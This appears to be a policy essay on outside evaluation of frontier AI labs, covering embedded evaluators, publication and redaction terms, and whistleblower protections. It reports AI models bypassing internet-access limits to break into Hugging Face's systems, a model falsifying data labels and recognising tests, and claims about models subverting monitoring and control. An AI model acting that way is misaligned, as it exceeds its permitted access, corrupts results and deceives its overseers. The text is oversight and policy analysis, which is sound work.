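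Readers learn the direction of the bias but not its size. A careful author would drop a weak and irrelevant claim, whoever it offended. But a wish to keep a company happy could affect the author's judgment of which claims are weak, perhaps without the author noticing. It would help to know whether METR was as quick to drop weak claims that favored the companies, but its summary doesn't cover this.

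METR's reluctance to compare companies may be the more damaging concession, because it weakens the evaluators' own theory. If an outsider influences companies by publishing its judgement, that judgement has to make a badly run company lose something, such as a customer or a good recruit. People who might take their business or their labour elsewhere need to know which company did worse, and they can't learn that from a finding about four companies together.

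Disclosure helps even less with the silent exit. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. If the companies with the worst private reports are the most likely to leave, the public report will make the industry look safer than it is. METR could publish the number of departures without naming anyone, but so few companies build frontier models that readers might guess which ones left. Brundage (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. The silent exit is a good example, because a listed company can't quietly drop out of its annual audit when it dislikes the draft. The option to leave may also have influenced the private reports even if no company used it, since METR knew while writing each one that the company could still leave.

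Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from published judgements if the evidence behind them stays private. The science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods, so two competent evaluators could look at the same private data and disagree. Readers therefore need the evidence itself, whereas in a mature field they might reasonably accept the conclusion of someone who had seen it. If an evaluator admits to having been under pressure, readers have a reason to doubt the conclusion but still cannot check it.

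The pressure comes less from money than from the need for access to unreleased models, which donors can't provide. METR takes no payment from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A reader who commented on METR's summary of the pilot thought that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

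That may be less true than it was in the spring. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, but they can choose which ones. In October 2026 Anthropic was already working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations. An evaluator that refuses poor terms risks losing the work to one that accepts them. A shared standard could prevent this if every credible evaluator declined to work below its minimum. But as SecureBio applies AEF-1, an evaluator with too little access can still go ahead, provided it reports the shortfall.

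## The case for evaluators working inside the company

When an evaluator admits that it had too little access, readers know to be cautious, but nobody has examined the risks it missed. Some evaluators therefore want to work inside the developer while it trains and uses a model, with much the same access as its staff. They believe an outsider who first sees a model days before launch is too late to find the most serious problems or do much about them.

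### Why testing the finished model comes too late

In the standard example, from 2026, OpenAI models bypassed limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

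Developers often use a model internally long before they release it. During that period, a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Objecting to the public launch would not prevent either, since both can happen before it. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. A tester who can only send prompts to a checkpoint can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

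Apollo's other reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes tests of a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Apollo had for three days. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its text showed awareness of an evaluation in 41–51% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In another of Apollo's tests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon wrote a greeting to the evaluators in its chain of thought.

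More testing time would not stop a model from recognising a test. An embedded evaluator can partly avoid this problem by reading records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where the model has less reason to expect a test, and by checking what its training rewarded.

Two early trials give some idea of what embedding can achieve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had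 to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The March trial is better evidence for embedding evaluators than the Hugging Face case, because it revealed weaknesses without relying on an incident. That case shows that late testing misses some failures, but not that evaluators working inside OpenAI would have predicted this one.

The argument for embedding evaluators is also weaker for some risks, such as customers getting help with a biological weapon. Most customers can't seek that help until the model launches, and the version that matters is the final one with its safeguards. A late test examines that version, so it is still needed even when evaluators are embedded.

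### One claim at a time

An evaluator inside a company could look at almost anything, so it needs a way to choose. Apollo's method is to test specific claims about safety. OpenAI wants such claims too, and Constantin reports that it expects each one to name the risks and conditions it covers, along with its assumptions and limits. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims in two stages, as quoted by Mowshowitz. In slightly plainer words, they are:

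- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo Research defines subversion as a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. The claims depend on one another. Clean test results mean little if the model recognised the tests, so Apollo also looks at internal use. A clean record of internal use means little if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, which the claim about detectability addresses. If that claim is false, the evidence for the two before it is weaker.

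Refuting one of these claims could matter during training as well as at launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. By that standard, a false claim could be a reason to pause training, perhaps months before launch. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as something it is building towards, which is not a promise to stop training without them.

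Apollo Research argues that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but that detecting scheming takes skills that product development doesn't require. It says outside organisations can gather that expertise and spread it across several developers, provided that outside review becomes normal practice and doesn't depend on a single cooperative company. Apollo adds that a third party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets.

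Cotra's criticism applies to this last point, since readers cannot check a conclusion without the evidence. Embedding makes this problem worse, because as evaluators gain deeper access, a larger share of what they see is secret. Apollo partly addresses this through its permission to describe the limits of its work in public, which it calls "meta-transparency". It plans to list the questions it could not assess alongside the ones it could. Under Apollo's own principles, embedded evaluators also need influence on decisions, which these measures do not guarantee.

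### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Charnock and colleagues describe the commitment as ongoing. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes as "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

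Employee-level access could mean many things, since a receptionist and a head of research are both employees. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it as the access given to staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. They also propose that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason.

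In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, urged the company to keep Altman's promise. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they worried that OpenAI might use their departure to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

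Anthropic published its update on independent evaluators on October 15. OpenAI's agreements followed a month later.

### What OpenAI agreed with four organisations

On November 16 OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, the company presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

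The four assignments differ a good deal. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. The team gets access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to training checkpoints, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. There is only a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitors as well.

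Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, as well as selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents.

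Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement is an odd fit for a programme meant to show the public how a company manages risk.

One of the six headings in OpenAI's published protocols, scoping and iteration, covers what evaluators examine and how they can change course. In practice, OpenAI sets the limits and evaluators choose what to do within them. METR can set its own priorities and revise its experiments as it learns more, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access and resources. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected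 its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests, even though the terms Transluce lists don't oblige it to explain a refusal.

The protocol on a secure, on-site environment trades some of the evaluators' independence for greater access. Charnock and colleagues argue that physical security lets a company show visitors systems it would not risk exposing remotely. OpenAI will supply devices and workspace for Transluce's staff and pay for their computing, but will not pay them a fee. They can bring some of their own tools. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds, but a nervous company might stretch "confidentiality" to exclude someone with a record of speaking out. Evaluators may also worry about who else can read a harsh finding they draft on the company's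 laptop.

OpenAI controls conversations with employees more tightly. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If another employee gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms that the information is right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

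An engineer might mention over lunch that the team skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. Apollo can look for the missing results in the records it has. If it can't settle the matter that way, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and asking may reveal who talked. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, and it stops the company from suppressing a claim without leaving a record. But it puts a heavy burden on employees. Korbak et al. wrote in October that former colleagues at the company had become afraid to speak as they used to.

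OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually limits where someone can work for a while after an assignment. Charnock and colleagues list it among the protections for intellectual property, since evaluators could otherwise carry one developer's secrets to another. It could also protect the findings, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism. Transluce's list of terms doesn't include a cooling-off period for its staff. Disclosure matters for organisations as well as individuals. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

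The publication terms are more generous than those in the passages OpenAI released in 2025, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything based on an unreleased model. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on its remaining three claims. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. The protocol also provides for responsible disclosure periods, which normally give a company time to fix a weakness before anyone describes it publicly.

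Transluce can disclose that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo describes a slightly wider right, which also lets it explain how redactions affect readers' ability to assess its own conclusions. This matters when a redaction leaves a conclusion unchanged but removes the evidence a sceptical reader would want to check.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the case for embedding, because risks from internal use were among Apollo's main reasons for moving evaluators inside. If the internal model proves deceptive, Transluce can tell OpenAI and a committee of its parent foundation's board, but the public presumably won't find out unless OpenAI releases the model.

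### Who hears a dispute, and whether it can reach a release

Transluce has described how it can contest OpenAI's decisions. It first raises any disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a group within the OpenAI Foundation's board that provides independent oversight. If those steps fail, it can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI can't hide evidence from the committee by calling it confidential.

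Transluce gives no deadline for any of these steps, which is a serious gap in a six-week pilot. If a dispute about access takes three weeks to reach the committee, half the assessment is over, and evaluators may sensibly drop the request and continue with the access they have.

The procedure is mainly about the evaluators' working conditions. Transluce could use it to complain that OpenAI had withheld transcripts, but the terms don't specifically cover a recommendation to delay a launch. Still, Transluce's right to "raise concerns" with the committee looks broad enough to include one. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. If it still has that authority, an embedded evaluator can take an objection to people who could act on it. The published contract excerpts include no such route for ordinary testers.

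But Transluce doesn't describe any obligation for the committee to answer, or any way to delay a launch while it deliberates. A tester who found a flaw two days before launch could write to the committee that evening and see the model released before getting a reply. Embedding helps more by making such late discoveries rarer. An evaluator who has watched a model for months can object while the company still has time to retrain it, when a delay is less disruptive and nobody has announced a launch date.

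### Anthropic's arrangements

For its November 5 reviews, METR could tell readers when Anthropic's redactions affected its findings. Apollo and Transluce obtained similar terms from OpenAI, though Apollo's agreement also rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models, and so presumably still decides whether to launch them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board. METR's redaction terms include no similar arrangement.

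| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Non-public safety information |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | METR's own reviews |
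| Redaction | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Can explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disputes | OpenAI's dispute protocol | Company contact, executives, then board committee | None reported |
| Power over release | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Whether this is employee-level access

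Transluce, a participant in OpenAI's programme, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", although it expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had. This criticism is telling because Transluce had just signed the deal and had no obvious reason to play it down.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment and looks like a retreat from it. He also reports that former OpenAI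 safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

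The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI's own risk assessors can presumably message a colleague without first asking the company's permission, so the programme fails the definition that Charnock and colleagues propose. But OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small. Outside evaluators with unrestricted access to Slack would come across secrets unrelated to safety, and Charnock and colleagues count such incidental discoveries among the drawbacks of embedding. A better test will come in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

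Wider access would still leave open what a company must do with a warning. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each developer would make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and would publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. A recommendation to postpone a launch would then get some public response, although on a quarterly schedule that response might well come after the launch. Evaluators would eventually take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company and its board had failed to address them. Transluce's list of terms with OpenAI contains no such step.

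## The case for a legal right to report to government

An evaluator who has failed to persuade a company's board may want to warn a government, but doing so can breach an NDA. Some employees, whistleblower advocates and legislators therefore want laws that let people with inside knowledge report to officials and that protect them if the company retaliates. They think contract terms give too little protection, because the developer drafts them and can offer worse ones next time.

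The campaign began with employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the signatories complained about broad confidentiality agreements. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but a contract worker can't count on getting that coverage.

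Legislators have mostly had such employees in mind, so outside testers often get less protection from the resulting laws, and sometimes none.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This definition excludes freelance red-teamers and other contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

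The act is less clear about people who work for evaluation organisations. A researcher at METR is an employee who assesses such risks, and the definition doesn't specify who the employer must be. Since the act calls for liberal interpretation, a lawyer could argue that it covers the researcher. But the developer must notify every covered employee of these rights, for example by posting notices in its workplaces or writing to each employee once a year, which suggests that the legislature meant the developer's own staff.

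A covered employee may report a violation of the act's safety and transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger qualifies only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

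The employee can make either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Journalists and other evaluation organisations are not on the list. The developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports.

Under SB 53, an employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees because a company's motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns, and an outsider has almost no way to tell whether that is true. A court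 can also grant temporary relief during the case and award legal fees.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but considers the secure channel a step forward. Other employees can still use section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law that protects reports of legal violations. According to LegalFina's summary, it does not protect employees who reveal trade secrets.

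SB 53 lets any member of the public, including an outside tester, report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But nearly all the incidents it defines involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, so a red-teamer who deliberately provokes it before launch has no incident to report. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and this route offers no protection from retaliation.

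### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with co-sponsors from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed it in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill with protections that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it is on hold until a senator calls it up. Neither version had become law by August.

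The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect a freelance red-teamer whom OpenAI pays directly. But it restrains only an "employer", defined as someone who pays the person for their work. METR takes no payment from developers, so no developer would count as its researchers' employer. Even when a developer pays SecureBio, SecureBio pays the researcher. The bill would stop SecureBio from punishing that researcher for a report, but it would not stop the developer from doing so. A vendor's contract workers have much the same problem.

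Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to close this gap by protecting any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the early history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law against corporate fraud. The law's sponsors complained that narrow readings had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later widened the wording. It seems wasteful to repeat the mistake by leaving out evaluators, whose job is to find the problems the bill is meant to bring to light.

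Under the bill, a person could report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A breach of a state law such as SB 53 would not qualify by itself. The report could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the employer with authority to act.

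No contract could waive these rights. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, damages and double back pay. Double back pay for a two-week contract is a small sum, and a freelancer's main loss is usually future work, so the bill's ban on blacklisting might help more.

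### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, shareholders and those who work for contractors or suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the person who reports, so a developer could not lawfully cancel an evaluation organisation's contract because one of its researchers had gone to the authorities.

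The report has to concern a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers, but a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Someone reporting a breach can go straight to the authorities without telling the company first. They can go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent, or if the authorities fail to act in time. An NDA does not make them liable for a disclosure, even one containing trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to reveal the breach. If the company then treats them badly, it has to prove it had reasons other than the report.

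The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors among the intended users, along with employees, shareholders and managers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone "professionally connected" to a provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An evaluator under contract to a developer seems to qualify. For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but no legal protection, and Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that early users were exposed to retaliation.

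### British law

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects "workers", a wider group than employees that includes many agency staff. The group excludes people who genuinely run their own business, as many expert red-teamers probably do.

The act lets workers report a wide range of problems. A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if it is neither illegal nor catastrophic. The worker can tell their employer, the organisation responsible for the problem, a lawyer, or a regulator on an official list. Stricter conditions apply to telling anyone else, including the press. Tribunals can award uncapped compensation.

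An agreement between a worker and their employer is void so far as it prevents a protected disclosure. An evaluation organisation's NDA with a developer is between two organisations, so this rule does not override it. The list of regulators is another weakness, since Britain has no frontier AI regulator to put on it.

The table shows whether each law would protect an outside tester from retaliation.

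| Outside tester | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU directive | British law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer paid by the developer | No | Yes | Yes | Only if they count as a worker |
| Contract worker paid by a vendor | Probably not | Against the vendor | Yes | Often, against whoever sets their terms |
| Employee of an evaluation organisation | Probably not | Against their own employer | Very probably | Against their own employer |
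| The evaluation organisation itself | No | No | Yes, if connected with a person who reports | No |

### Two American limits on NDAs

Two older federal rules protect some disclosures by outside testers in the United States. The first is an immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). An individual may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The company can't win a trade secret claim against that person under federal or state law. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't can't claim extra damages or legal fees under the act from the person it failed to tell.

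This immunity removes one threat, but the company can still end the contract, and the statute doesn't expressly bar a breach of contract claim over information that is confidential but not a trade secret. The immunity protects individuals, so an evaluation organisation that sent a report in its own name could not safely rely on it.

The second is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It prohibits anyone from impeding an individual's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA. Gitau and colleagues stress that the SEC doesn't need to show that the NDA stopped anyone from reporting. They want the same approach for AI, because a person who wrongly believes an NDA binds them will stay silent even if no court would enforce it.

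The rule doesn't depend on who employs the individual, so it covers staff of evaluation organisations. One of them could tell the SEC that a developer had promised investors thorough testing and then skipped it. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and a company can release a dangerous model without misleading them.

### When a hasty launch is legal

Most of these protections require a suspected breach of law or a fairly specific danger. Testers often object instead that they had too little time to find out whether the model is dangerous, and releasing a model without knowing this may be lawful.

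Sayidali and colleagues see the federal bill's danger standard as the answer to lawful but risky conduct. They imagine an employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would protect that employee. The bill would help, because the employee could name the danger. It would help much less if a tester could report only that the developer had cut short experiments that might have revealed a danger.

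The wording makes this harder. Gitau and colleagues object that a person would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company responded inadequately, and they find no comparable statute that requires both. A company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They would delete the phrase about responding appropriately. That would help, but the tester would still have to show a substantial and specific danger.

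Making inadequate testing a breach in itself is more promising. SB 53 does this indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must then comply with that framework. It must also summarise outside evaluators' involvement when it deploys a new model, and it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing and allows three days has probably broken the law. However, the act gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a company that promised nothing definite would not have broken the law by allowing only three days.

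Whatever a company has promised, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. How much testing is enough is open to argument. A regulator could use AEF-1 as a yardstick, although neither law makes that standard binding.

### One contractor, two jurisdictions

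Suppose a developer hires a freelance biologist to run four experiments on an unreleased model, then brings the launch forward. A week before the launch, the biologist has finished one experiment and found nothing alarming, but thinks the model should wait.

California's SB 53 doesn't protect the biologist, who is not an employee. If the developer's published framework promises that outside experts will complete their tests before every launch, the biologist has a suspected violation and can describe it in confidence to the attorney general, with immunity from a trade secret claim. The developer can still drop the biologist from future work. If the framework promises only to consult experts where appropriate, the biologist has a professional opinion but no clear violation to report.

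The federal bill would make retaliation unlawful but would not fully solve the second problem, because one clean experiment and three unfinished ones are weak evidence of a specific danger, and the developer would say the completed test was an appropriate response.

Now suppose the biologist lives in Dublin and works for the developer's Irish subsidiary. The directive covers freelancers, and the biologist can argue that one experiment out of four falls short of the AI Act's duty to evaluate. The directive protects them even if that argument is wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for it. They can report anonymously through the AI Office's tool. If the company works out who reported and cancels the contract, it has to justify the cancellation.

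The biologist is much safer in Dublin, but the model may well launch on schedule. The AI Office can demand information and ultimately restrict or withdraw a model, but it has no duty to decide within a week. The directive gives national authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and normally up to three months to give feedback, and even those deadlines don't bind the AI Office.

A biologist in California who sent the same report to Brussels would take an extra risk, because the American trade secret immunity covers only disclosures to American officials. This gap matters because EU law currently imposes the clearer duty to test, while many of the testers work in the United States.

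### Leaks, bad faith and slow regulators

Opponents of wider reporting rights worry that each additional person allowed to share secrets with officials makes it more likely that a dangerous technique will leak, and that developers might respond by showing outsiders less. SB 53 addresses part of this concern by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to weigh trade secrets and public safety before passing them on. The objection applies more strongly to the federal bill, which permits reports to any member of Congress, because congressional offices are poorly suited to storing instructions for a biological attack. It would be better to limit reports to a short list of recipients with secure systems.

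Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information, but a method of breaking a model's safeguards is usually not classified, so this exclusion would not keep the most hazardous material from becoming public.

Bad faith is easier to handle, though a tester with a grudge, or with friends at a rival company, could file a report just before a launch. The protections depend on a reasonable belief or reasonable grounds, and EU countries must penalise people who knowingly make false reports. A report also doesn't stop a launch by itself, which limits the damage a malicious one can do.

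The doubts about regulators are more serious. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for at most $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the companies subject to these penalties, which all have revenue above $500 million. The law also provides no power to halt a release. Britain's AISI has the technical expertise but no power to compel anyone. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both.

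Congress could give federal officials the power to act on a tester's report while removing some of California's protections for the people who make such reports, unless it wrote equivalent ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. A separate House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Either draft could displace parts of California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

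Advocates can reply that a report still matters after a launch. A company that expects the attorney general to hear about a skipped test has a reason not to skip it, and an official who learns of a problem late may still get the model changed. These are good reasons to protect testers, but these laws would rarely delay a particular release. To make such delays more likely, a legislature would have to require an official to answer a tester's report before the launch, and accept that mistaken reports would sometimes delay safe models.

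## The case for testers the developer cannot choose or dismiss

Reporting rights help only the testers a developer has let in. The developer can leave out anyone it expects to object and stop inviting those who do. Some researchers and critics therefore want somebody else to assign the testers. Their usual proposal is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set requirements. A member of Fathom, which developed the idea, complains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

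### Selection, money, access and friendship

A developer that selects its testers can prevent objections to a release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that was refused a top rating could go to another agency. This gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, and securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings. An AI developer can similarly get lenient testing without asking for it, by inviting back the testers who caused the least trouble. Those testers may sincerely believe everything they write. Government designation alone did not make the rating agencies strict.

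In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some evaluators evidently worry about this in their own field.

Money can lead a tester to soften an objection. METR takes no cash from developers but uses their models for free, a benefit Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. These financial ties are the weakest part of the case against METR, because a donor's shares give a tester only a remote reason to suppress a finding, and nobody can test a model without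 using it.

Payment is a more direct problem when a commercial tester hopes to sell other services to the company it tests. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs. Under that rule, Goodfire could not both help OpenAI debug its training and verify the result.

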